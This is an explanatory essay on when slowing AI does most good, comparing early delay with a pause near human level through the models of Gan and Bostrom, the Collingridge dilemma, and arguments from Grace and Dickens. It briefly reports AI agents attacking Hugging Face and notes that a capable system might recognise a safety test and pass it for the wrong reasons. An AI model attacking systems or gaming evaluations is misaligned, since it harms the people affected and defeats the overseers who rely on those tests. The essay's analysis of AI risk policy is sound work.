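# Slowing AI early or near human level: when delay is worth most

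## What it means to buy time, and why the stage matters

Some researchers, AI developers and campaigners think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Their most common worry is that humans would permanently lose control of it. One response is to buy time, which means taking any action that makes dangerous AI arrive later than it otherwise would. People who want to buy time disagree about whether a month of delay does the most good well before AI can match skilled people at most work, or when it is about to.

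Buying time includes more than a ban. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) also counts slowing research in general, moving people and money away from the riskiest work, and halting some category of work until researchers are highly confident it is safe. The possible means she lists range from cutting the supply of computing power to publishing fewer results.

### What the time is for

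Delaying AI is useful only if people use the extra time. The obvious use is technical safety research, which includes alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended) and work on checking that systems do what people intend. Legislators could write laws and set up inspectorates. Voters, officials and developers might also come to see the risk more accurately. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of a proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argued in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, gives society longer to prepare and to solve the problems it brings.

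These uses of time need not all be most valuable at the same stage. *Slowing AI*, a blog post about the period just before critical models arrive, says that by then there would be stronger models to help with safety research, a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems look like, a bigger safety field, and governments already trying to act. Developers also can't spend the extra time and money needed to make a particular model safe, known as the alignment tax, until that model exists. The post concludes that time near the end is roughly more valuable, but that how much more is unclear even for a single goal. It also says that the world may by then be much crazier and changing much faster, which would be bad for slow processes such as legislation.

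The economist Li Gan has put the timing problem into a formal model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, splits the danger in two. State hazard comes from keeping a model running at whatever level AI has reached, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from moving up to a stronger model that nobody yet understands, and it depends on the size of the move, whatever its speed. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that shrinks both. A companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the monthly hazard of catastrophe as

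[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

where F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

In Gan's scenario, progress from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, and Gan assumes three quarters of the total danger falls in those last 3 months. A year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. These values come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's own assumptions rather than measurement, so I would not rely on them.

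The model's structure is more useful, and it gives reasons both to slow down early and to wait. Safety knowledge accumulates, so early research protects every later AI system. The case for waiting is that stronger AI may make safety research more productive and that later findings have less time to become outdated. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

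### What people mean by a pause

Much of the argument has been between people with different measures in mind. David Manheim, who took part in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, was most surprised by how misleading the terms were. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* quotes him as saying that many opponents were against something other than what supporters wanted to propose.

A pause halts the training or deployment of more capable AI systems, whether by one developer, one state or many, while a slowdown only lowers the pace. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post, proposes stretching the amount of progress made in 2025 over five to ten years, partly because nobody would then have to pick the right moment to stop or restart. One reader replied that the right speed is also hard to pick, and that governments can probably enforce a halt more easily. In Gan's terms, a slowdown spreads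 the same gains over more months, so it adds state hazard, leaves step hazard unchanged, and is worthwhile only if people learn enough in the meantime. A pause suspends step hazard while it lasts. A slowdown can still be fast by ordinary standards. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it for the 80,000 Hours podcast, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

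How long a pause can last depends on who stops. A developer that stops alone uses up its lead, the time by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. Its pause may be able to last longer than the original lead, but not indefinitely. In the example in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. If everyone stops together, nobody loses ground and the pause can in principle last for years, but it needs verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres.

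A rule that seems to apply to everyone can also slow some developers more than others. *Slowing AI* gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above a set size, which would hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up. More expensive computing power would slow all developers about equally.

Delaying deployment is also different from delaying training. If a government stops a company from releasing a model, the company can still build the next one privately. A commenter on Katja Grace's 2026 post *AI pause the case for ASAP* called a halt to public deployment alone "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought it roughly neutral, because it would slightly weaken the incentive to develop AI but greatly reduce outside scrutiny of internal systems.

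The chips idled by a halt to training could be used in different ways. In one version, they all serve paying customers; in another, the freed computing power goes to safety research. Under Gan's formula for learning, the first version produces safety knowledge at half the usual rate, and the second at a little over twice the usual rate. Two pauses of equal length could therefore differ about fourfold in how much safety knowledge they produce.

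### Dates and stages

"Early" here refers to what AI can do rather than to the calendar. Early delay takes effect well before human-level AI, and late delay takes effect when human-level AI exists or is one step away. A campaign that starts today may still produce late delay. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) concedes in a footnote that by the time governments have the political support and the legal framework, "as soon as possible" may already have become "at human level".

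Human-level AI is AI that does most jobs, including AI research, about as well as skilled people, but authors set the threshold differently. Dickens counts a system as human-level if it does most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. The AI Futures Project uses milestones that include the Automated Coder, which fully automates software engineering, and top-expert-dominating AI, which outdoes the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* dates its scenarios by the arrival of fully automated AI research and development. In Gan's scenario, the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI are 18 months apart at full speed, and all of the danger in the model lies between them. Two people who both want to "pause at human level" could therefore disagree about whether to stop before or after that dangerous period.

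The ability to do AI research matters most because once AI systems can do research work in place of people (AI labour), each model speeds up work on the next. Gan assumes that research at the top of the scale runs ten times as fast as at the bottom with the same computing power. The same ability would make AI useful for safety research, so the help and the danger arrive at about the same stage. A date such as 2030 could fall before or after that stage.

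The date still affects the conditions under which AI reaches a given stage. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated only around 2045, China will be about as likely as the United States to lead, the safety field will have had 20 more years to prepare, and the acceleration afterwards will probably be slower.

An early delay may also shrink before the dangerous stage arrives. Carry-over is the share of the delay that remains when dangerous AI arrives. If a twelve-month pause makes dangerous AI arrive three months later, the carry-over is a quarter. The usual worry is overhang, the computing power or methods that accumulate unused during a pause and allow faster progress after it. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that waits a year has four times as much. Quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of research, so if the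 developer goes back to dividing its chips as before, it will move twice as fast as it would have at the same capability a year earlier.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The disagreement about timing is older than modern AI. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that people can't predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects show, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control easily. He called this the dilemma of control. His example was the car, which designers and governments could have changed easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time the harm was clear, change had become slow and expensive because so much else depended on cars. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes the two halves of the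 dilemma, which Collingridge named the "prediction horn" and the "control horn".

People who would save delay until AI is near human level emphasize how hard it is to predict the dangers. The dangerous systems don't exist yet, so research and rules aimed at them now may address the wrong problems. People who would slow down at once emphasize that a technology gets harder to control as money, habits and political interests gather around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes nearly the same problem as an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

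In Collingridge's account, waiting brings knowledge. With AI, it may also bring better tools for fixing the problem, which strengthens the case for waiting. But a late correction is possible only if there is still something to correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that controls usually lag behind a harmful technology and then catch up. This counts as success, the article adds, only where nature can absorb the harm without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. A permanent loss of control over AI would not meet that condition.

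According to the same article, the dilemma has been less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Nuclear power and civil aviation have good records, partly because their risks are concentrated in fairly few facilities run by competent organisations. Diffuse and weakly defined capabilities have been much harder to manage. AI seems to belong to both groups, because frontier training is concentrated in a few big data centres but the resulting abilities spread everywhere.

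Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong. This seems to favor pausing early, since a government can lift a pause, but Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, doubted that it would be so simple and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent. Croy objected more generally that keeping options open costs money, and that someone who can't predict a technology's harms can't say how much to spend on doing so. He thought the problem could be resolved because prediction comes in degrees, and most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance of their harms and knowledge that arrives too late.

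### The debate since 2022

In December 2022, Grace complained that people worried about AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. In 2023 thousands signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking developers to pause for six months. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism then hosted the debate that Alexander summarised, in which everyone thought AI was dangerous but nobody would defend the six-month pause. The subject came up again in the summer of 2026. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Grace and Dickens argued for pausing as soon as possible, and news that AI agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face changed the mood. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from August, called a pause or slowdown "pretty likely".

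By then there were three fairly distinct main positions. The first is to save delay for the last stage before dangerous AI, when the available models would be most useful for safety research. People in the 2023 debate called this the "surgical pause". Grace and Dickens argue that developers and governments should slow down as soon as they can, because stopping takes a long time to arrange and may get harder. The third position is to prepare now for a later pause by building the means to carry it out, including verification and a trigger (a test result or event, agreed in advance, that starts the pause).

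## The case for saving delay until AI is near human level

The argument for waiting is that if developers, voters and governments will accept only a limited amount of delay, it should come when each month reduces the risk most. Supporters of a late pause think this means the last months before developers deploy the critical AI models, a period they call "crunch time".

### What is different in crunch time

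Besides better models and a bigger safety field, *Slowing AI* predicts that AI companies will be more aware of the risk by then, and that new opportunities for action may appear. Many of these differences depend on people realising they are near the end. A government that doesn't realise this will behave as it did before. Researchers who can't tell which model is the critical one will benefit less from having it.

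The field will be more crowded when AI is near human level, so the total effort to influence AI will be larger, but any one person or organisation will probably have less influence. A month of delay could therefore be worth more to the world then than earlier, even though a single campaigner's work in that month is worth less. This difference matters to someone choosing a career or a charity, but much less to a government deciding when to stop training runs.

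Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. According to *Pause For Thought*, she thought the armchair research done before interesting AI existed, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends that still confuse it. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described roughly the direction modern safety research is taking. Alexander thought Bostrom had said some useful theoretical things and had also guessed at practical directions, and that a few of those guesses were right but most now seem outdated.

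Belrose used this history to argue against pausing at all, but it also supports pausing late. If she is right, an extra year of safety research in 2014 would have achieved much less than an extra year does now. The history is weaker evidence about the future, because researchers in 2014 had nothing resembling a modern language model to test, while researchers today have systems that may be fairly similar to the dangerous ones. The next improvement in research quality could therefore be smaller than the last.

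In an online exchange in 2026, one participant said that pausing shortly after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, would have achieved almost nothing useful. They guessed that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help significantly with the problems under discussion. The other participant doubted that AI would help where people needed it, because training works best where there is a lot of data or quick feedback. AI could therefore speed up coding and science long before it was any use for philosophy or long-range strategy. The first participant replied that philosophy needs no slow experiments, so AI could speed it up a great deal if it could do philosophy at all. Both the tenfold figure and the judgement about GPT-4 are guesses that can't be tested.

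Even if the guesses are right, they favour waiting only if using delay now leaves less for later. The participant who made them thinks of pausing as drawing on a limited supply, and finds this view most reasonable where less responsible developers are catching up. *Slowing AI* values time near human level more than earlier time, but mostly rejects the idea of a limited supply, arguing that a policy that slows dangerous AI today would make similar policies more likely in future. It makes an exception for a leading company's lead over its rivals, which can't be used later if it is used up now, and so advises anyone slowing AI early to choose measures that preserve that lead. The case for saving delay is therefore stronger for voluntary pauses by leading companies than for laws that bind everyone.

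### The surgical pause

In the 2023 debate, the plan for a late pause, called the surgical pause, grew out of dissatisfaction with the open letter that asked for a six-month halt. According to *Pause For Thought*, most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare to train their next big model anyway, so the halt might have no effect. The surgical pause keeps the idea of a short halt but adds the questions of when to start and how long to stop.

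A pause should start right before someone invents dangerous AI, and its length should depend on how far behind rivals are. Alexander supposes that the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West should then pause for 1.9999 years, which gives safety research as much time as possible while the West still reaches dangerous AI before China.

A single leading company could in principle slow down near human level on its own by using up its lead. Alexander notes that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had made promises like this, which varied in how believable they were.

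He also acknowledges that people might not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI or how big the lead is. Supporters of the surgical pause answer that both estimates should be very conservative. A conservative estimate of the lead simply means a shorter pause. But a conservative estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive undermines part of the plan, because the developer has to stop earlier, when its safety researchers have weaker models to work with. If its best guess could be off by two years either way, it would have to stop two years before that date to be safe, so the pause would hardly be late.

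Delay carries its own risks, which is another reason to keep a pause short and time it carefully. Alexander thinks there is about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, but he also thinks that without AI, there is a better than even chance of human extinction or severe social decline over the next century. He concludes that short, carefully tailored pauses could greatly improve the odds that AI goes well without much increasing the danger of that decline. Someone who sees no such danger in a world without AI has less reason to limit delay.

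Someone can believe that late delay is worth more without believing that all delay should be saved for it. In *Is it time for a pause?*, an essay on their blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper say the most important thing is to pause when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". They would also slow AI development immediately, then slow it further later. This makes sense if slowing now doesn't use up the later pause.

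Cotra and Piper would stop before training the model that could replace people. Other versions put the pause after a developer has built such a model but before it releases the model widely. This difference affects the main argument for waiting, because it determines which model safety researchers can study. If the developer stops before training, they can study only the next most capable model. Stopping afterwards lets them study the dangerous system itself, which should teach them more, but somebody then has to keep that system contained.

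### Bostrom's model

The most detailed argument for a late pause comes from Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people now alive should want a superintelligent AI to start operating, if what they care about is the length and quality of their lives. On this view, waiting is harmful because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and might get a better surgeon by waiting a year, but might die before then.

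His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everybody is below 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

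The choice of when to launch needs two more quantities. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the yearly rate at which safety research shrinks p. (If p falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, which is 2.5%, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. Under a constant r, Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

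p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and immediately if the risk is already lower. The reasoning is that another year of waiting removes roughly r × p from the risk of a disastrous launch. It also exposes each person to a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that might have gone well. People should wait while the gain is bigger than the loss.

If research cuts the risk by 5% a year, this rule means launching when the risk is about 32%. If research cuts it by 50% a year, the rule means waiting until the risk is about 3%. The longest waits come at rates in between, because waiting achieves too little when progress is very slow, and the work is soon finished when progress is very fast. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls 10% a year, and 1.7 years if it falls 90% a year.

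The case for late delay comes from a second version of the model, in which safety research speeds up when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, a term Bostrom deliberately leaves undefined. If research proceeds at a constant rate, there is no reason to prefer late delay to early delay. Phase 1 is the time until a developer could first deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and deployment at scale. Researchers have only forerunners of AGI to study in Phase 1, but in Phase 2 they can run the AGI itself under controlled conditions, probe its behaviour and perhaps use it to do safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns as researchers finish the easier problems.

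He works through eight scenarios. The table shows the one in which AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. The last column is calculated from his rates.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 38.7% |
| Phase 2a: very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 27.0% |
| Phase 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 20.2% |
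| Phase 2c: back to the old pace | 5 years | 5% | 15.6% |
| Phase 2d: slow progress | no limit | 2% | falls slowly |

In the first 0.3 years after AGI, a little under four months, researchers remove about 30% of the remaining risk. In a period of the same length before AGI, they would remove only about 1.5% of it. At that earlier rate, they would need seven years to match the first 0.3 years after AGI, and almost 13 years to match the whole 1.3 years of fast progress.

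The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years. By then the risk is 20% and research is back to cutting it by 5% a year. The waiting rule ends the pause there because another year would lower the risk by one percentage point but expose people to roughly a 2% chance of dying before a successful launch. The best pause is still 1.3 years in the full model, which also discounts future years at 3%, counts life after AGI as twice as good as life now, and gives each extra year of life a little less value than the one before.

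*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also reports results for a decision-maker who can speed up the arrival of AGI as well as pause after it. The next table gives both results for scenarios where the risk falls 5% a year before AGI.

| Time until AGI by default | Starting risk | Best pause after AGI | Best launch date if Phase 1 can be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 9.4 months | 3.7 years before AGI's default date |
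| 5 years | 50% | 1.3 years | 3.7 years before |
| 5 years | 80% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years after |
| 10 years | 20% | 3.6 months | 8.7 years before |
| 10 years | 50% | 1.3 years | 8.7 years before |
| 10 years | 80% | 1.3 years | 2.8 years before |
| 20 years | 20% | 3.6 months | 18.7 years before |
| 20 years | 50% | 11.1 months | 18.7 years before |
| 20 years | 80% | 1.3 years | 12.8 years before |

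In all eight scenarios, the best pause after AGI lasts at most 6.3 years, and when the starting risk is 1%, the best choice is not to pause.

The plans in the last column go well beyond saving delay for later. With AGI five years off and a 50% starting risk, the best plan is to skip all five years of Phase 1, have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. Launch would come earlier, but the extinction risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%. With AGI 20 years off, skipping Phase 1 raises that risk from about 10% to about 26%. Keeping Phase 1 at its full length is best only in the riskier cases, such as an 80% starting risk with AGI five years away.

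Bostrom, who sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also has a practical reason for concentrating on Phase 2. He thinks the timing of AGI may be difficult to change much, because it depends mostly on how hard AGI is to build and on investment by fierce competitors. Company leaders or policymakers may, at least in some scenarios, have more choice over the pause before deployment.

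### Where the late advantage comes from

The rates in the model are assumptions. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect safety research to speed up once AGI exists, but he cites no measurements for the 70% or the 25%. The finding that late time is worth many times more than early time therefore restates his assumptions. How much AI would speed up safety research is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model.

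The eight scenarios don't test this assumption either. They differ in how far away AGI is, how quickly the risk falls beforehand, and how quickly it falls during the five years of Phase 2c. All have the same burst of 0.3 years at 70% followed by a year at 25%, so none shows what happens if the windfall is small.

As a rough calculation, suppose campaigners could either secure 1.3 years of delay before AGI or try for 1.3 years after it and perhaps fail. Assume that the early delay carries over in full, and that without a late pause the developer launches as soon as it can. With AGI five years off and a 50% starting risk, the early delay lowers the risk at launch from 38.7% to 36.2%, while a successful late pause lowers it to 20.2%. Judged by risk alone, trying for the late pause is better if its chance of happening is above about 14%. If the two late rates were 25% and 10% instead of 70% and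 25%, that chance would need to be about 37%. Waiting can therefore still be the better choice if the windfall is fairly weak, but only if a late pause seems reasonably likely.

In the model, the windfall is also the same size however much research came before it, so someone who skips 20 years of Phase 1 still gets the 70% rate when AGI arrives. This seems doubtful, because researchers need methods, tools and trained colleagues to probe a new system productively for four months, and much of their work in Phase 1 is preparing these. If early research makes the windfall bigger, the model undervalues early time and the case for rushing through Phase 1 is weaker than the table suggests. The model could also overvalue early time, since early research might solve some of the easy problems that would otherwise have made the windfall so large.

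In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can keep an AGI running in the laboratory for years, experiment on it and use it as an assistant with no risk of causing the disaster they are trying to prevent. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* described the plan, with some disbelief, as building superintelligence as soon as possible and keeping it in a box until it is safe. Gan's formula, by contrast, adds a monthly hazard for keeping an AI model running at a dangerous level. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous around the time of AGI, through new bioweapons or war, and he tests a doubling of the death rate during the pause. With AGI five years off and a 50% starting risk, the best pause is still 1.3 years. But this change only makes waiting more dangerous, so it favours a quicker launch and doesn't count against having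 built AGI early.

Late delay is also worth more only up to a point. In the five-year scenario, safety research returns to its early pace after 1.3 years of pausing, and after 6.3 years it cuts the risk by only 2% a year, compared with 5% before AGI. On these numbers, someone who wants six months of delay should take all of it late, but someone who wants 15 years should take a good part of it before AGI. The published results don't show this because the optimisation lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 but not lengthen it, and because nobody in these scenarios wants to wait that long, although how long people want to wait depends on whose interests count.

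### Whose interests count

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He calls this a "person-affecting" perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one that includes everyone who might live in future. If AI kills everybody, he counts only the remaining years of the current population as a loss. His earlier work gave a lot of weight to future generations, and in a 2003 paper he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

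The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, but he found Bostrom's new paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects to the paper's exclusion of future people and also to its treatment of the living. The model mostly measures how long and how pleasantly people live, but people want other things as well, and many care about what happens after their deaths. Häggström expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

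Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom does say he leaves the impersonal perspective for future work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

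Several readers made related complaints in the comments when Bostrom posted a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and predicted that others would quote the paper loosely as support for speeding up AI. A commenter called habryka said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. He also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without the condition they depend on. For instance, it calls surgery the appropriate analogy, but that follows only for someone who accepts its moral assumptions.

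Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his all-things-considered view. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated position, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He said that wanting one's children to live well favours later launch dates, while wanting one's parents to live favours earlier ones. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end would need the separate analysis of extinction risk that he had set aside. He agreed that people might well quote the paper in the way Kulveit feared. He told habryka that governments don't give much weight to distant generations either, and that his older papers were even further from how governments actually decide.

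Another reader put the objection as a choice between two deals. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The simplest version of the model treats the two as equal, even though the survivors in the second deal could have descendants and the first will probably leave nobody. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. His reply is fair about the number but doesn't answer the reader's main point, because the later versions of the model also give no weight to whether there are future generations.

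The same reader rebuilt the constant-rate model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the best launch date counting only people alive today is about eight months away, and it gives them 1,120 expected years of life. Giving up a tenth of those years moves the launch to 11 years away, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6% and still leaves people with 1,008 expected years. No launch in the rerun came sooner than four years, even in the cases where Bostrom had found that people should launch immediately.

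This is probably the most telling result in the exchange, because it takes such a small change in values. That change lengthens the best delay to a decade or more, and in Bostrom's own five-year scenario the special value of late delay is used up long before then. Someone who cares even moderately about future generations could therefore accept all his rates and still want some of the delay to come early. The rerun does not show that early delay is better than late delay, because it assumed a constant rate of safety progress.

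In Bostrom's model, the best length for a pause also depends on what he assumes about medicine, because people keep dying during the wait. If the death rate during the pause fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. Readers complained that he treats advances in longevity medicine as a side case when they might be a safer way to save the same lives. Bostrom agreed that such advances would justify waiting longer, and added that AI short of superintelligence might help produce them. He took this as another reason to have any pause as late as possible.

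### Who would be able to pause

In the model, one decision-maker controls both dates, but Bostrom says that nobody has such control. Different actors want different things, and an attempt to get the ideal date could produce a worse one. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

The advice to hurry through Phase 1 depends most on control, because speeding up early and then failing to pause is worse than carrying on as normal. One commenter compared the strategy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible second. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, skipping Phase 1 and then pausing for 1.3 years leads to a launch at a risk of about 26%. Skipping Phase 1 and launching immediately means a risk of 50%, compared with 39% for carrying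 on as normal with no pause.

Someone who saves delay without speeding anything up takes a smaller risk. If the late pause never comes, they lose only the early delay, which by these rates was worth fairly little. The case for a late pause is therefore stronger than the case for rushing towards it, although Bostrom's slogan combines the two.

Adjusting the length of a pause to safety test results can also work better than fixing it in advance. In a further version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the AGI is and gives equal weight to seven risk levels between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. With AGI five years away, testing lengthens the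 average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. He also assumes that the tests can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The model leaves out the possibility that a system capable enough to recognise a test might pass it for the wrong reasons.

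Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive ways to pause is for a leading developer to use up its own lead. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become a permanent ban. But the pause would be short. When Bostrom wrote, the leading developer was only a few months ahead, and he could not tell which one it was. In the five-year scenario, a lead of just under four months would cover the period when safety research moves fastest and deliver nearly two thirds of the benefit of the full 1.3-year pause. Pausing for the remaining year would require rivals to stop too. If American and Chinese projects were level at that point, he suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

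## The case for slowing AI as soon as possible

People who want to slow AI as soon as possible doubt that a late pause will happen, and they think that even if it does, it will end long before researchers have finished the work. The first objection is mostly about politics, but the second would still matter if every government were sensible.

### Grace's answers to the reasons for waiting

Katja Grace often hears people say they would pause AI at some point, but not yet. In a 2026 post, she lists four reasons they seem to have and answers each with a claim she considers at least as likely to be true.

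Grace argues that nobody can time a stop for the last possible moment, because stopping will take a while and AI will keep getting more dangerous in the meantime. This is a reply to the first reason for waiting, which is that a last-moment stop gives safety researchers the most advanced AI to work with. *Stop AI Now*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, divides the process into three steps: the US government decides to stop and opens talks with China and perhaps a few others, those countries agree on how to stop, and then the rest of the world joins. One of Grace's readers thought the US government could get about 80% of the way by telling the big American developers to stop and working out the details later. Another expected the first round of talks to fail and a later round to produce an agreement that took effect two years afterwards.

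If the second reader is right, people should start arranging a pause years before they need it, but the pause itself could still begin late. Someone who wants to pause at human level and expects the arrangements to take three years can start them three years ahead. Grace's first answer therefore supports campaigning early more than pausing early. But nobody knows when AI will be three years from human level, so a careful planner would start arranging the pause now and might have to pause early as a result.

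The second reason is the idea that delay is in limited supply, which Grace calls "pausing credit". Like *Slowing AI*, she thinks pausing now would make a later pause more likely, rather than using up the supply. Many people don't support pausing because they think it is impossible, and the machinery for a first pause would make a second one easier. A reader who disagreed said the main obstacle is that few people expect AI to be dangerous soon, and that this is changing quickly. He accepted that the machinery would help, but pointed out that governments could build most of it without pausing. He thought the best time to pause was still more than a year away.

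People also worry that if developers paused and AI then seemed harmless, voters might turn against all safety work, especially if the pause had hurt the economy. Grace answers that the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless because it has come to believe that technological progress can't be stopped. She argues that people would become more active if they saw institutions change the course of a technology. One reader doubted that the public hates AI, given that AI apps have topped the app-store charts for years.

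Grace disagrees with the last reason for waiting, that current models aren't dangerous yet. She thinks some of them are somewhat dangerous, and that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are. Since models improve so quickly, she thinks waiting until everyone is confident of the danger would mean starting very late.

Several readers complained that Grace never says what "pause now" would mean. Another read her as asking people who favour waiting whether they have a good reason not to start now whatever pause they would want later. On that reading, she only needs to show that the usual reasons for waiting are weak. She does this fairly well for the backlash and the credit, where neither side has much evidence. Her answer to the first reason is weaker, because even if nobody can stop at exactly the right moment, stopping at roughly the right moment could still be worth much more than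 stopping years earlier.

### Why stopping may get harder

In his reply to Grace's post, Dickens concedes that it would be hard to get countries to agree to pause now, and hard to implement the agreement. He thinks a pause at human level would be harder still, for four reasons.

One reason to slow AI early is that AI that can do most jobs would be extremely valuable, so companies would have more to lose by stopping and would lobby harder against it. *Stop AI Now* argues that stopping gets harder even before that stage, because each day AI companies get richer, more chips and data centres come into use, and the rest of society depends more on AI.

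A second reason is that AI research may become easier to hide. Dickens argues that if AI is good enough to speed up safety research, it can also speed up AI development, probably by more. Today a government that wants to stop AI research has to watch large teams with specialist skills. If one person in a garage could do the same work with the latest model, that person would be much harder to catch.

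The third reason applies mainly to a developer that plans to save its lead and use it for safety work at the end. At that point, continuing might kill everyone, but pausing would certainly ruin the company's profits, and a rival might go on to kill everyone anyway. Dickens can't imagine developers assessing the risk rationally under so much pressure to believe that continuing was safe. This argument matters less for an international agreement, since a company that has to stop anyway gains little by convincing itself that continuing is safe.

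Finally, a society with human-level AI might be too different for old plans to work. Such AI could replace human labour by working faster and more cheaply, and its owners could copy it as often as they liked. Dickens doesn't claim to know how this would affect the economy or politics, but he argues that people who plan to carry out a policy after a radical transformation are assuming that the policy will survive it.

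Dickens also gives what he calls an important counterpoint, that unemployment could create enough political will to outweigh the economic temptation to continue. The public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs. He hopes this will happen soon, but he doesn't think it is a reason to put off trying to slow AI. The counterpoint damages his argument more than he suggests, because the temptation and the resistance both grow as AI gets better at people's jobs. Dickens can show that the pressure to continue will increase, but not that it will increase faster than the pressure to stop.

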